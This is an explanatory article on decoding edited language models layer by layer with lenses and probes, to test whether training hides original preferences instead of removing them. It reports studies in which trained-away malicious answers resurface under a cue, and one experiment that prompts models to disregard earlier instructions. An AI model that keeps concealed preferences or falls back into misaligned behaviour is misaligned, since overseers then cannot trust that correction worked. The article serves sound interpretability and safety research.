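# Layer-by-layer decoding of where an edited language model's preferences diverge from the original's

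## What would it mean for an edited model to keep its original preferences inside?

Large language models answer fairly consistently when asked to choose between two states of the world, and further training can change which one they choose. The training may have replaced the old preference, or it may have left the old preference in place and reversed it just before the output. Researchers can't tell which happened from the answers alone, so they try to find out with layer-by-layer decoding. They read off the preference at successive layers of the original and edited models and look for the layer where the two diverge.

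Suppose a model must reply "A" or "B" to a prompt about which of two states of the world it would prefer. Option A is that the United States introduces a national carbon tax, and option B is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to fight inflation. The original model answers A. Its developers then train it towards different preferences, and the edited model answers B. Something in the network has changed, but nobody can tell from the answer where the change is, or whether some part of the edited network still leans towards the carbon tax.

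### From the prompt to the answer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The stream starts as a representation of the token, and each layer then reads it, computes something and adds the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of such models, explains that the stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Parts of each layer also read the streams at earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes in detail. This is how the content of both options can reach the last position, where the model has to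 answer.

After the last layer, the unembedding normalises the vector, which rescales it, and then uses a matrix to turn it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation at a middle layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, applied it to the stream at every layer and confirmed for each prompt that the result at the last layer matches the model's real output.

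Only two logits matter in a forced choice. The margin is the logit of the option the original model prefers minus the logit of the other option. If the model can only say A or B, a margin of $m$ gives the originally preferred option a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is about 95% at $m=3$ and about 5% at $m=-3$. A negative margin means the preference has reversed. The margin is defined by outcome rather than letter, so when the two options swap places and the carbon tax becomes option B, the margin becomes the logit of B minus the logit of A.

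### What counts as a preference

A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, since a model may favour one letter. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks each question in both orders, in most experiments repeating each prompt ten times, and records how often the model chooses each outcome. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. The paper interprets the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into an even split.

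From many such choices they fitted utilities, numbers whose differences predict the choices. Their version is a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their means by the combined spread of the two curves:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

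The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a utility has meaning only in comparison with others. To save queries, the procedure repeatedly selects pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, then refits the utilities.

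Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this fitting on seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted the same kind of utilities to choices between tasks.

The numbers measure something narrower than the word "preference" suggests. Zhou and Ackerman also promised the models that their best or worst outcomes would follow if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges chose the writing done for preferred outcomes only 51.2% of the time, so it was no better, though the writing did improve when the models were simply told to try hard. Preferences can also change with the setting. Mazeika and colleagues found utilities stable when they buried the question in software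 engineering logs, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports substantial shifts between deployment contexts, mostly on subjective matters such as trade-offs between harms. So when comparing two models, the original preference means a regularity in forced choices under a given prompt, and both models must be given that same prompt.

### The edit

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that define the network, to make example answers to prompts more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the derivation. When the answers are single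 letters, DPO acts directly on the margin, because everything except the difference between the two letters' logits cancels out. Either kind of training can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and learn a correction to each chosen weight matrix. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) writes this correction as the scaled product of two smaller matrices.

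Mazeika and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make an edit of this sort, which they call utility control. They wanted a target that no single person had chosen, so they simulated a citizen assembly, in which a representative sample of people deliberates on a contested question. For each question they drew six profiles from 2023 US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and added a party affiliation at random. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then voted in the role of each citizen, and the share of votes became the target probability.

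Mazeika and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,196 such questions to give the letters A and B probabilities that matched the citizens' vote shares. If one citizen in six sided with the original model, training moves the margin towards $\ln(1/5)$, or about −1.6. A second term in the training objective penalised changes to the residual stream at every layer, but only on general instruction-following text. They kept the unembedding matrix frozen. On 2,550 further questions, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, the model named its own highest-utility outcome 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities.

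For the preference questions, the model chooses a single token, and the objective depends on the probabilities of two letters at that position. Any internal computation that produces those probabilities satisfies the objective equally well. Most answers also did not need to change. The before-and-after figures imply that the edited model reversed between 17% and 36% of the test answers, and those are the only questions where anyone can look for an old preference beneath a new one.

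### Where the change might lie

Late overwrite is the hypothesis that the edited model still computes the original preference in its middle layers and reverses it only near the output. Its margin would then follow the original model's, staying positive through most of the network, and drop below zero in the last few layers. Alternatively, the training might have changed how the middle layers weigh the two outcomes. The two models' margins would then match in the early layers and diverge in the middle ones, and the edited model would never develop a strong preference for the old answer. Or the change might start in the early layers, for example in how they represent the phrase "carbon tax", and carry through every later layer. The margins would then differ from the first layer at which either model shows a preference.

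The following margins, invented for a network of 32 layers, illustrate the patterns.

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Edited: late overwrite | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |
| Edited: change in the middle layers | 0.2 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Edited: change from the early layers on | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The three edited models give the same answer with the same confidence. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final margin is in effect a running total (with the rescaling in the unembedding held fixed), and very different layer contributions can add up to the same total. More questions of the same kind will not help distinguish the models, because all three could give the same answers to every question.

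Something like this happens in real models. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed OLMo 3.1 32B through its stages of training. The base model, which had only been pretrained, leaned towards harmless options in its later middle layers, then cancelled most of that leaning before the output. Supervised fine-tuning removed the internal leaning but barely changed the output.

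An early change may be harder to tell from a middle one than the table suggests. In the 28-layer model that *Semantic Gravity Wells* traced, the probability of the word in question stayed near zero through the first 22 layers. A change that begins early could therefore go many layers without showing up in the margin, and finding it may take probes, which are small classifiers trained on a single layer's activations.

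Some internal opposition to the final answer is also normal. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) removed the attention component of each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in turn and measured how the margin between a target answer and its rival changed. On 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer clearly raised the target's margin and another clearly lowered it. After DPO, 11 layers still lowered it on average. Finding a few layers in an edited model that favour the old answer therefore does not prove late overwrite, which requires the running total across layers to favour the old answer until late in the network.

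The suspicion behind late overwrite predates these measurements. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, strengthens a different one, or adds a "wrapper", a small transformation such as negation on top of an ability that remains intact. They worked with small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. One transformer could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count another letter, using strings where the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the simplest solution was to keep the old count and add a constant. In cases like this, they could often locate the wrapper in the latter half of the network and restore the old ability by removing a few weights or neurons.

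Counting letters is very different from ranking policies, and the simplest wrapper, a late layer that negates every preference, cannot explain the assembly experiment. It would have turned 73.2% agreement into roughly 27%. The edited model reversed some answers and kept most, so if its last layers do the reversing, they need information about which questions to reverse. Either they compute that information themselves or earlier layers supply it. If earlier layers supply it, the middle of the network has changed as well, even if the old preference is still there.

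### Why the location matters

A developer who has trained a preference away would want to know whether it can return. Under late overwrite, an unusual prompt or a little more training could disable the last few layers' correction and let the old answer through. A change that runs through the whole network seems more durable. That link between depth and durability is plausible but remains a conjecture, and the evidence that trained-away behaviour returns comes from experiments on outputs.

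Behavior that training seems to have removed can return in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and the malicious answers almost disappeared on the standard questions. When a prompt asked for replies in the form of a Python string, as in the earlier coding data, the model gave malicious answers 0.41% of the time. That rate is low, but it is about ten times the rate without the cue, and the model gave no malicious answers before any of this training.

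Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to the carbon tax case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in stages on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, then tried to flip the resulting models' answers. When the second stage had reversed the preference from the first, scaling down the second stage's weight changes flipped 59% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, and 48% in the opposite case. When both stages had trained the same preference, it flipped 1% at most. This is partly a result of the method, because shrinking the last change moves the weights back towards their earlier state. Further fine-tuning towards the opposing side also flipped more answers in reversed models, at 37% and 35%, than in models whose stages had agreed, at 20% and 26%. Prompts did not have this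 effect. An instruction to disregard earlier instructions and give the other side's answer flipped only 2% and 6% of the reversed models' answers.

Even a complete return to the original behaviour would not settle whether an edited model had kept its original preferences inside. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that fine-tuning against the direction of earlier post-training quickly takes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, but that is not enough to conclude that the old mechanisms were there all along. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote a change of behaviour directly into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. In some runs the behaviour largely reverted, yet no run undid more than 2% of the edit, so the old behaviour had returned by some means other than reversing the edit.

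## How is an answer read from a middle layer with a lens?

A middle layer produces a vector, so comparing two models at that layer requires a rule for turning the vector into scores for options A and B. A lens is such a rule, built on the model's own unembedding. It scores every token in the vocabulary and needs no human-labelled examples. Researchers mainly use the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which differ in what they do to the vector before applying the unembedding. Different lenses can also give different options the higher score for the same vector.

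### The logit lens

The logit lens treats every layer as if it were the last. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied GPT-2's unembedding directly to vectors from its middle layers. Very early layers often gave nonsense, but later guesses were sensible and gradually converged on the final prediction, often coming close well before the last layer. After the fragment "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was at first "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive".

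For a forced choice, the researcher runs the prompt once and stores the residual stream at its last token after each layer. Call the vector after layer $\ell$ $h_\ell$. The logits at that layer come from the normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Each row of $W_U$ is a direction belonging to one token, so if the original model prefers option A, the margin at layer $\ell$ is

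$$m_\ell = (w_A - w_B)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference for any pair of tokens. In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit lens puts "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect" at the end of "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a".

The formula gives a margin at every layer, including layers where the model is far from answering with a letter. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to fake-news detection posed as a choice between A and B. In the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word, and the study looked for its signal in the upper layers instead. Suppose the logits for A and B at some layer are −4 and −5, far below those of hundreds of words. The margin is still 1, and A's probability calculated over the two letters alone is 73%, so it is worth checking how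 high the letters rank before reading such a margin as a leaning.

### What each layer adds

*IG-Lens* (2026) describes the logit lens as giving the level of a prediction at each depth, not the change each layer makes to it. Direct logit attribution gives those changes.

In most current models, the final normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, $s$, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Those constants can be folded into the direction $w_A-w_B$. With $d$ for the result, the logit lens margin is $d\cdot h_\ell/s_\ell$. The last vector is the starting vector $h_0$ plus the outputs $u_1,\dots,u_L$ of the layers, so the final margin splits into one term for each:

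$$m_L=\frac{d\cdot h_0}{s_L}+\frac{d\cdot u_1}{s_L}+\dots+\frac{d\cdot u_L}{s_L}.$$

This works because every term is divided by the same number, the scale $s_L$ of the final vector in that run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) fixes the scale in the same way, which lets it add up the contributions of attention and feed-forward components separately.

The logit lens divides by a different scale at each layer, so subtracting one lens margin from the next does not give the same increments. One example is an invented network with three blocks and a starting vector that favours neither option.

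| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added along $d$ | 2 | 6 | −12 |
| Running total | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| Scale $s$ after the block | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Logit lens margin | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Contribution to the final margin | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 |

The contributions add up to the final margin of −1. So do the changes in the lens margins (2, 2 and −5), but they make the early leaning and its reversal look larger than they are on the final scale.

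The sum is exact, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing, because removing anything also changes the normalisation scale. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed each attention head's output from the final vector, recalculated the normalisation and compared the change in the logits with the head's attributed contribution. In the original model, the attributions were off by about 49% of the true effect on average. In versions of the model trained to work without normalisation, the two measures agreed. Models that apply a nonlinear cap to the logits need a further adjustment, because the cap stops contributions from adding up. For this reason, He and colleagues left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison.

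Direct logit attribution also ignores indirect effects. A middle layer might write nothing along $d$ but supply the information that later layers use to select A. The method would assign that middle layer a contribution of zero and attribute the choice entirely to the later layers.

### A reversal that never happened

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. A model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows what happens when this assumption fails.

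Let the middle vector be $h=(-1,2)$, and let the direction for A over B be $(1,0)$. The logit lens reads off the first number and gives a margin of −1, so the model seems to favour B. The later layers then swap the two numbers. The final vector is $(2,-1)$, the final margin is +2, and the model answers A. (Both vectors have the same length, so normalisation would rescale the two margins equally and leave their signs alone.)

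The later layers make the same swap whatever the question, so the final answer depends only on the second number, which already favoured A at the middle layer. A plot of these margins would instead suggest that a preference for B was overturned late in the network. Direct logit attribution seems to confirm this, since the vector up to the middle contributes −1 and the later layers add +3. If the middle vector had been $(-1,-2)$, the lens would again have given −1, but the model would have answered B.

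Nostalgebraist had noted that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same thing, which would make the lens fail. He argued that GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this because each layer adds to the existing vector, which makes it easy to leave most of the vector unchanged, and because training with weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

In real models the alignment is only partial. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that direct decoding in the middle layers was right only 5–8% of the time, compared with 30–36% after a learned linear correction. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) gives an example closer to the swapped numbers. Linear probes recovered a count almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997) from a model's activations averaged over the counted items. The logit lens gave the right number at most 23.4%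 of the time when applied to the same averaged activations. The probe's directions were nearly perpendicular to those of the unembedding, so the lens could barely detect the count.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed it after finding several problems with the logit lens, including bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities that the logit lens gave each token differed from those in the model's real output by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

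For a preference question, part of this problem is easy to fix by averaging over the two orders of the options. Suppose that at some layer the lens adds a constant $c$ to the logit of A relative to B, and let $m$ be the margin for the carbon tax without that constant. The measured margin is $m+c$ when the carbon tax is option A and $m-c$ when it is option B. Averaging the two removes $c$, but it does not correct the swapped coordinates in the example above.

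The failure was more basic in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible next token. At the end of a forced-choice prompt, such a readout would repeat the last piece of punctuation or formatting and give no information about the options.

The correction consists of a matrix $M_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, together called an affine map:

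$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The model stays frozen while the map learns. If $p$ is the model's final distribution over tokens and $q_\ell$ is the distribution from the lens, training minimises the average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the two-number model, a matrix that swaps the coordinates brings the divergence to zero, and the lens then correctly gives +2 in the middle. Belrose and colleagues started each map as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps on general text. The trained maps had much lower bias and predicted the model's final output better than the logit lens did.

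A lens could predict well by using features of the vector that the model ignores, so they ran two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In the second, they replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another text and checked whether the lens's and model's predictions changed in the same way. In Pythia-160M, the changes matched better at later layers, and at every layer they matched somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

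These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens depends mainly on irrelevant features. They don't show that the lens gives the model's leaning at that layer, because a feature can matter to the model when later layers use it to work out the answer. If nearly every training prompt containing "carbon tax" ends with the answer A, the phrase predicts A, and removing its representation from the model may well change the answer. A lens could then learn to give A at a layer where the model has recognised the phrase but hasn't compared the options.

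Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such jumping ahead in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they compared lenses on prompts with known intermediate steps. One question required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, whereas their own Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

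Belrose and colleagues argued that training a lens to match the model's own output does not reward it for learning more than the model has learned. This is a fair objection to probes trained on human labels, but the model's output also includes what the later layers compute. When *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* switched from the logit lens to a tuned lens, the circuit that completes "best of times" became visible six layers earlier. That alone does not show whether the tuned lens found information that the logit lens missed or anticipated the result.

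If an edited model overwrites its old preferences in late layers, a tuned lens that anticipates the final answer would hide that change. The lens is trained to match the edited model's outputs, which contain the new answers. The middle layers may already contain some information about which answers to reverse, and a lens trained on many preference questions could use it to show the new answer before the model has reversed its old leaning. Training on general text, as Belrose and colleagues did, should carry less of this risk because such text contains few forced choices between policies.

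### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried to avoid anticipation by measuring effects instead of training for prediction. They make a very small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and follow how it alters the final vector at the same position and later ones. The matrix of these rates of change is a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

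$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix and then applies the unembedding, giving logits $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In the two-number model, the Jacobian of the later layers is the swap for every input, so this lens also gives +2.

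The tuned lens learns to predict the output that usually follows a vector like this one. The Jacobian instead describes which outputs would become more likely if the vector moved slightly in a given direction. Because the movement is tiny, the Jacobian mostly leaves out the further associations that later layers would build on a larger change.

The averaging matters because a concept's effect in one prompt depends on that prompt. If the question asks which policy the model would *reject*, a stronger leaning towards the carbon tax makes the carbon tax's letter less likely. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would combine the model's general tendency to express a concept with the concept's particular role in that question. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate the general tendency. The result therefore shows content that the model could put into words at some point, if it expressed that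 content at all. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to study whether models recognise danger, warns against reading the result as a next-token prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as Mars in the question about colour. Each concept was a single word that appeared neither in the prompt nor in the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on two sets. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for a concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse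 at this than the logit lens through most of the network.

So each fitted lens did best on the test closest to its purpose. It is hard to say which test's ranking of the lenses should carry over to preferences, because a preference between two options is neither a hidden intermediate word nor quite a next-token prediction.

Averaging also has drawbacks. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that an averaged Jacobian would equal the best-fitting linear map if the model's vectors followed a Gaussian distribution. Departures from that distribution, along with the curvature of the layers being replaced, bias the lens and help explain why it fails early in the network. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that real hidden states are far from Gaussian and that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In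 four open models, the average differed visibly from the individual Jacobians.

They also derive which directions survive the averaging. The strength of the lens's response to a direction is the product of three factors: how large the direction's effects are, how steady they are across later token positions, and how consistent they are across contexts. If a direction raises A over B by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the lens doesn't show it, even though it matters in every context. A preference that training has tied to one question format could disappear in a similar way, because ordinary text contains little of that format.

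The text used to fit a lens affects its output. He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses for the same model, Ministral-3-8B, on English and on Chinese text. At one layer the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, whereas refitting on different text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. The lenses were more similar when the scores were broken down into underlying features, with the same dominant feature behind both top tokens for up to 78% of prompts. When measuring a preference, it is sensible to fit the lens on more than one body of text and check whether the margin keeps its sign.

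### Where the readouts change

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gave coherent readouts from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, which would be roughly layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer network. Below this band, the readouts were mostly noise. Within it, the same concepts stayed near the top from one token to the next, and the top tokens seldom matched the model's next word. In the last few layers, they matched it increasingly often, with a steep rise. Gurnee and colleagues call these last layers the motor layers, by analogy with the part of the brain that controls movement.

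The early layers may look quiet because of the lens rather than the model, since the average Jacobian has the most layers to replace there. But one experiment without the lens suggests that the model itself changes at about the same depth. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's internal vector shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% depth it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, tried a variant meant to read early layers more cleanly, the R-Lens, and found no improvement there on its own task.

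The change near the output matters more for late overwrite. Gurnee and colleagues told an unedited model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers, then became "edly", the next piece of the word, in the last layers. The earlier layers reflected the topic the model had been told to concentrate on, while the last layers had to produce the next token.

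An answer can also rank highly at some layers and then fall behind a competing answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the analogy "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The logit lens ranked "steward" highly at several layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

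A difference between an edited model's middle and final readouts is therefore weak evidence of an overwritten preference, because the original model may show the same difference on the same prompt. OLMo's base model, for example, cancelled a leaning without any edit. The edit can explain only how the difference changes between the two models, and measuring that change requires deciding which model's lens to use.

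### What no single token can show

All three lenses score single tokens, but "carbon tax" is normally at least two. Gurnee and colleagues found that "prompt injection" appeared as two separate words that a reader had to put together, and they have begun to extend the method to phrases. A forced choice seems to avoid this problem because A and B are single tokens, but the margin between the letters can be close to zero even when the model has a preference. This would happen if the model already favoured the carbon tax at layer 16 but had not yet connected it with the letter A.

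Looking at the top words instead of the letters doesn't fully solve this. The readout is an unordered list, so "carbon", "rates" and "better" could all appear without showing which policy is better. At some positions the top tokens make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is noise or content they failed to recognise. The few dozen directions active in the lens at any moment also account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

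Their removal experiments give a more specific reason for caution. When they removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions across a wide band of layers, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed. If choosing between two policies is more like answering an exam question than reasoning through several steps, the choice might barely depend on what this lens displays. They raise a related worry about misaligned behaviour that training has reinforced until it runs automatically. An edit trained in through thousands of forced choices could plausibly become automatic too.

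The averaged Jacobian is an approximate map, and nothing establishes it as the only correct one. It will miss some concepts and show others that play no part in the answer. Intervening along its directions introduces these errors into the model's computation, where they can do more damage than in a list of words. An old preference that appears in a middle-layer readout is a good reason to design a further test, but the readout can't replace that test.

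| | What researchers fit | What the lens assumes | How it can fail on a preference question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Middle layers store a leaning along the same direction as the output | Shows a reversal when later layers only move the leaning to another direction |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and an offset per layer, trained to match the model's final output | Whatever best predicts the output reflects the leaning at that layer | Shows the new answer too early, from clues that predict it, and hides an old leaning |
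| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, calculated by averaging rates of change over ordinary text | A direction has much the same effect in most contexts | Misses a leaning that depends on the question format, or shows a concept that does not affect the choice |

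## At what depth do probes find a preference, and does an edit move it?

A per-layer probe learns from examples which direction in a layer's activations best predicts the model's utilities, regardless of which output tokens the unembedding maps that direction to. A lens can show a preference only in terms of those tokens. Researchers have found preferences with probes at almost every depth of unedited models. Results on edited models are scarcer, and they don't yet show whether old preferences remain in the middle layers.

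### How a probe learns a preference

Training starts with utilities fitted to the original model's choices. The researcher then gives the model one outcome at a time and stores the residual stream at a chosen token after each layer. gilg_oscar, the account of the lead researcher on the largest such study, stresses that each score comes from a single task's activations, so the probe never sees the alternative. For outcome $i$ at layer $\ell$, let $h_{\ell,i}$ be the stored vector and $u_i$ the utility. A linear probe predicts

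$$\hat u_i = w_\ell\cdot h_{\ell,i}+b_\ell,$$

and ridge regression chooses the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (u_i-\hat u_i)^2+\alpha\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights. A probe on Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 weights, one for each number in the model's residual stream. Without the penalty, it could match 4,000 utilities exactly and still fail to predict the utilities of new outcomes. Researchers therefore choose the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, on one set of outcomes and measure accuracy on another. To predict a choice between two outcomes, they subtract one outcome's score from the other's.

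In the two-number model where the logit lens showed a reversal that never happened, the final answer depended only on the second number. A probe trained on that model's choices would put its weight on the second number and predict the choices correctly. But it would predict them just as well from a third number that carried the same information, even if every later layer ignored that number. So a probe can detect preferences that a lens misses, but it may also detect information that doesn't affect the answer.

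A probe may detect something other than a preference. If a model likes most writing tasks and dislikes most harmful requests, a probe that recognises harmful requests will predict many of its choices. The usual check is to train a second probe to predict the same utilities from the text alone, represented by word counts or another model's summary. Leaving whole topics out of the training set is a harder test, because recognising familiar topics no longer helps.

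### How well probes predict choices

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility in their Thurstonian model. The predictions improved with depth and were better in larger models. In the largest models, the best layer's probe was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But larger models also represent the text in more detail, so the improvement with size does not show whether the probes decode preferences or descriptions of the outcomes.

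Gilg and colleagues tested that distinction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using choices between tasks. The tasks came from five public collections: real ChatGPT conversations, short instructions, competition mathematics, requests that models tend to refuse, and prompts that bring a model's values into conflict. They took activations at the token that closes the user's turn in Gemma and at the last token of the prompt in Qwen. The probes' predictions for held-out tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen.

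The text-only baseline used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors. The probes beat the baseline in both models, and the gap widened when training covered 13 topics and testing used a fourteenth. The baseline was also trained on the utilities, so it may have learned some evaluation of its own. At the end of the user's turn, it separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probes did.

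Experiments that keep the task fixed and change what the model prefers give better evidence. In one experiment, a prompt said that the model hated cheese, and the model was then offered a maths problem about cheese. Across such prompts, changes in probe score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86. The correlation was 0.88 when a prompt made the model like the subject but dislike the type of task, or the reverse. Another experiment changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated an activity. The task matching that sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that only recognised a task's subject would have given the task the same score regardless of the stated preference.

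High accuracy on held-out tasks is limited evidence that a probe has found a preference. At layer 32 of Gemma, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Each new probe did almost as well as the first on held-out tasks, but only the first worked on topics missing from its training data. The others had learned associations specific to the topics in their training data.

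### Readable at most depths, effective at few

A separate sweep tested 20 of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers. The correlation was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly, so there was no single layer where a preference first appeared. By layer 2 the model can have done little more than combine words, so much of that 0.6 probably reflects what the task is about.

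The probes' direction also changed with depth. Probes from layers 2 to 17 pointed almost at right angles to those from layer 29 onward. From about layer 26 onward, a probe trained at one layer also worked at the other layers in that range.

To find out where the probe's direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding the direction to the residual stream at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. Steering changed the model's choices between layers 17 and 26. It was most effective at layer 23, where switching the sign changed the probability of choosing a given task by 94 percentage points. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6% of the residual stream's typical length.

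Steering therefore worked best nine layers before the preference was easiest to read. Part of the gap exists because steering acted on the words of the tasks, while the probe read the end-of-turn token, which collects information from those words later in the network.

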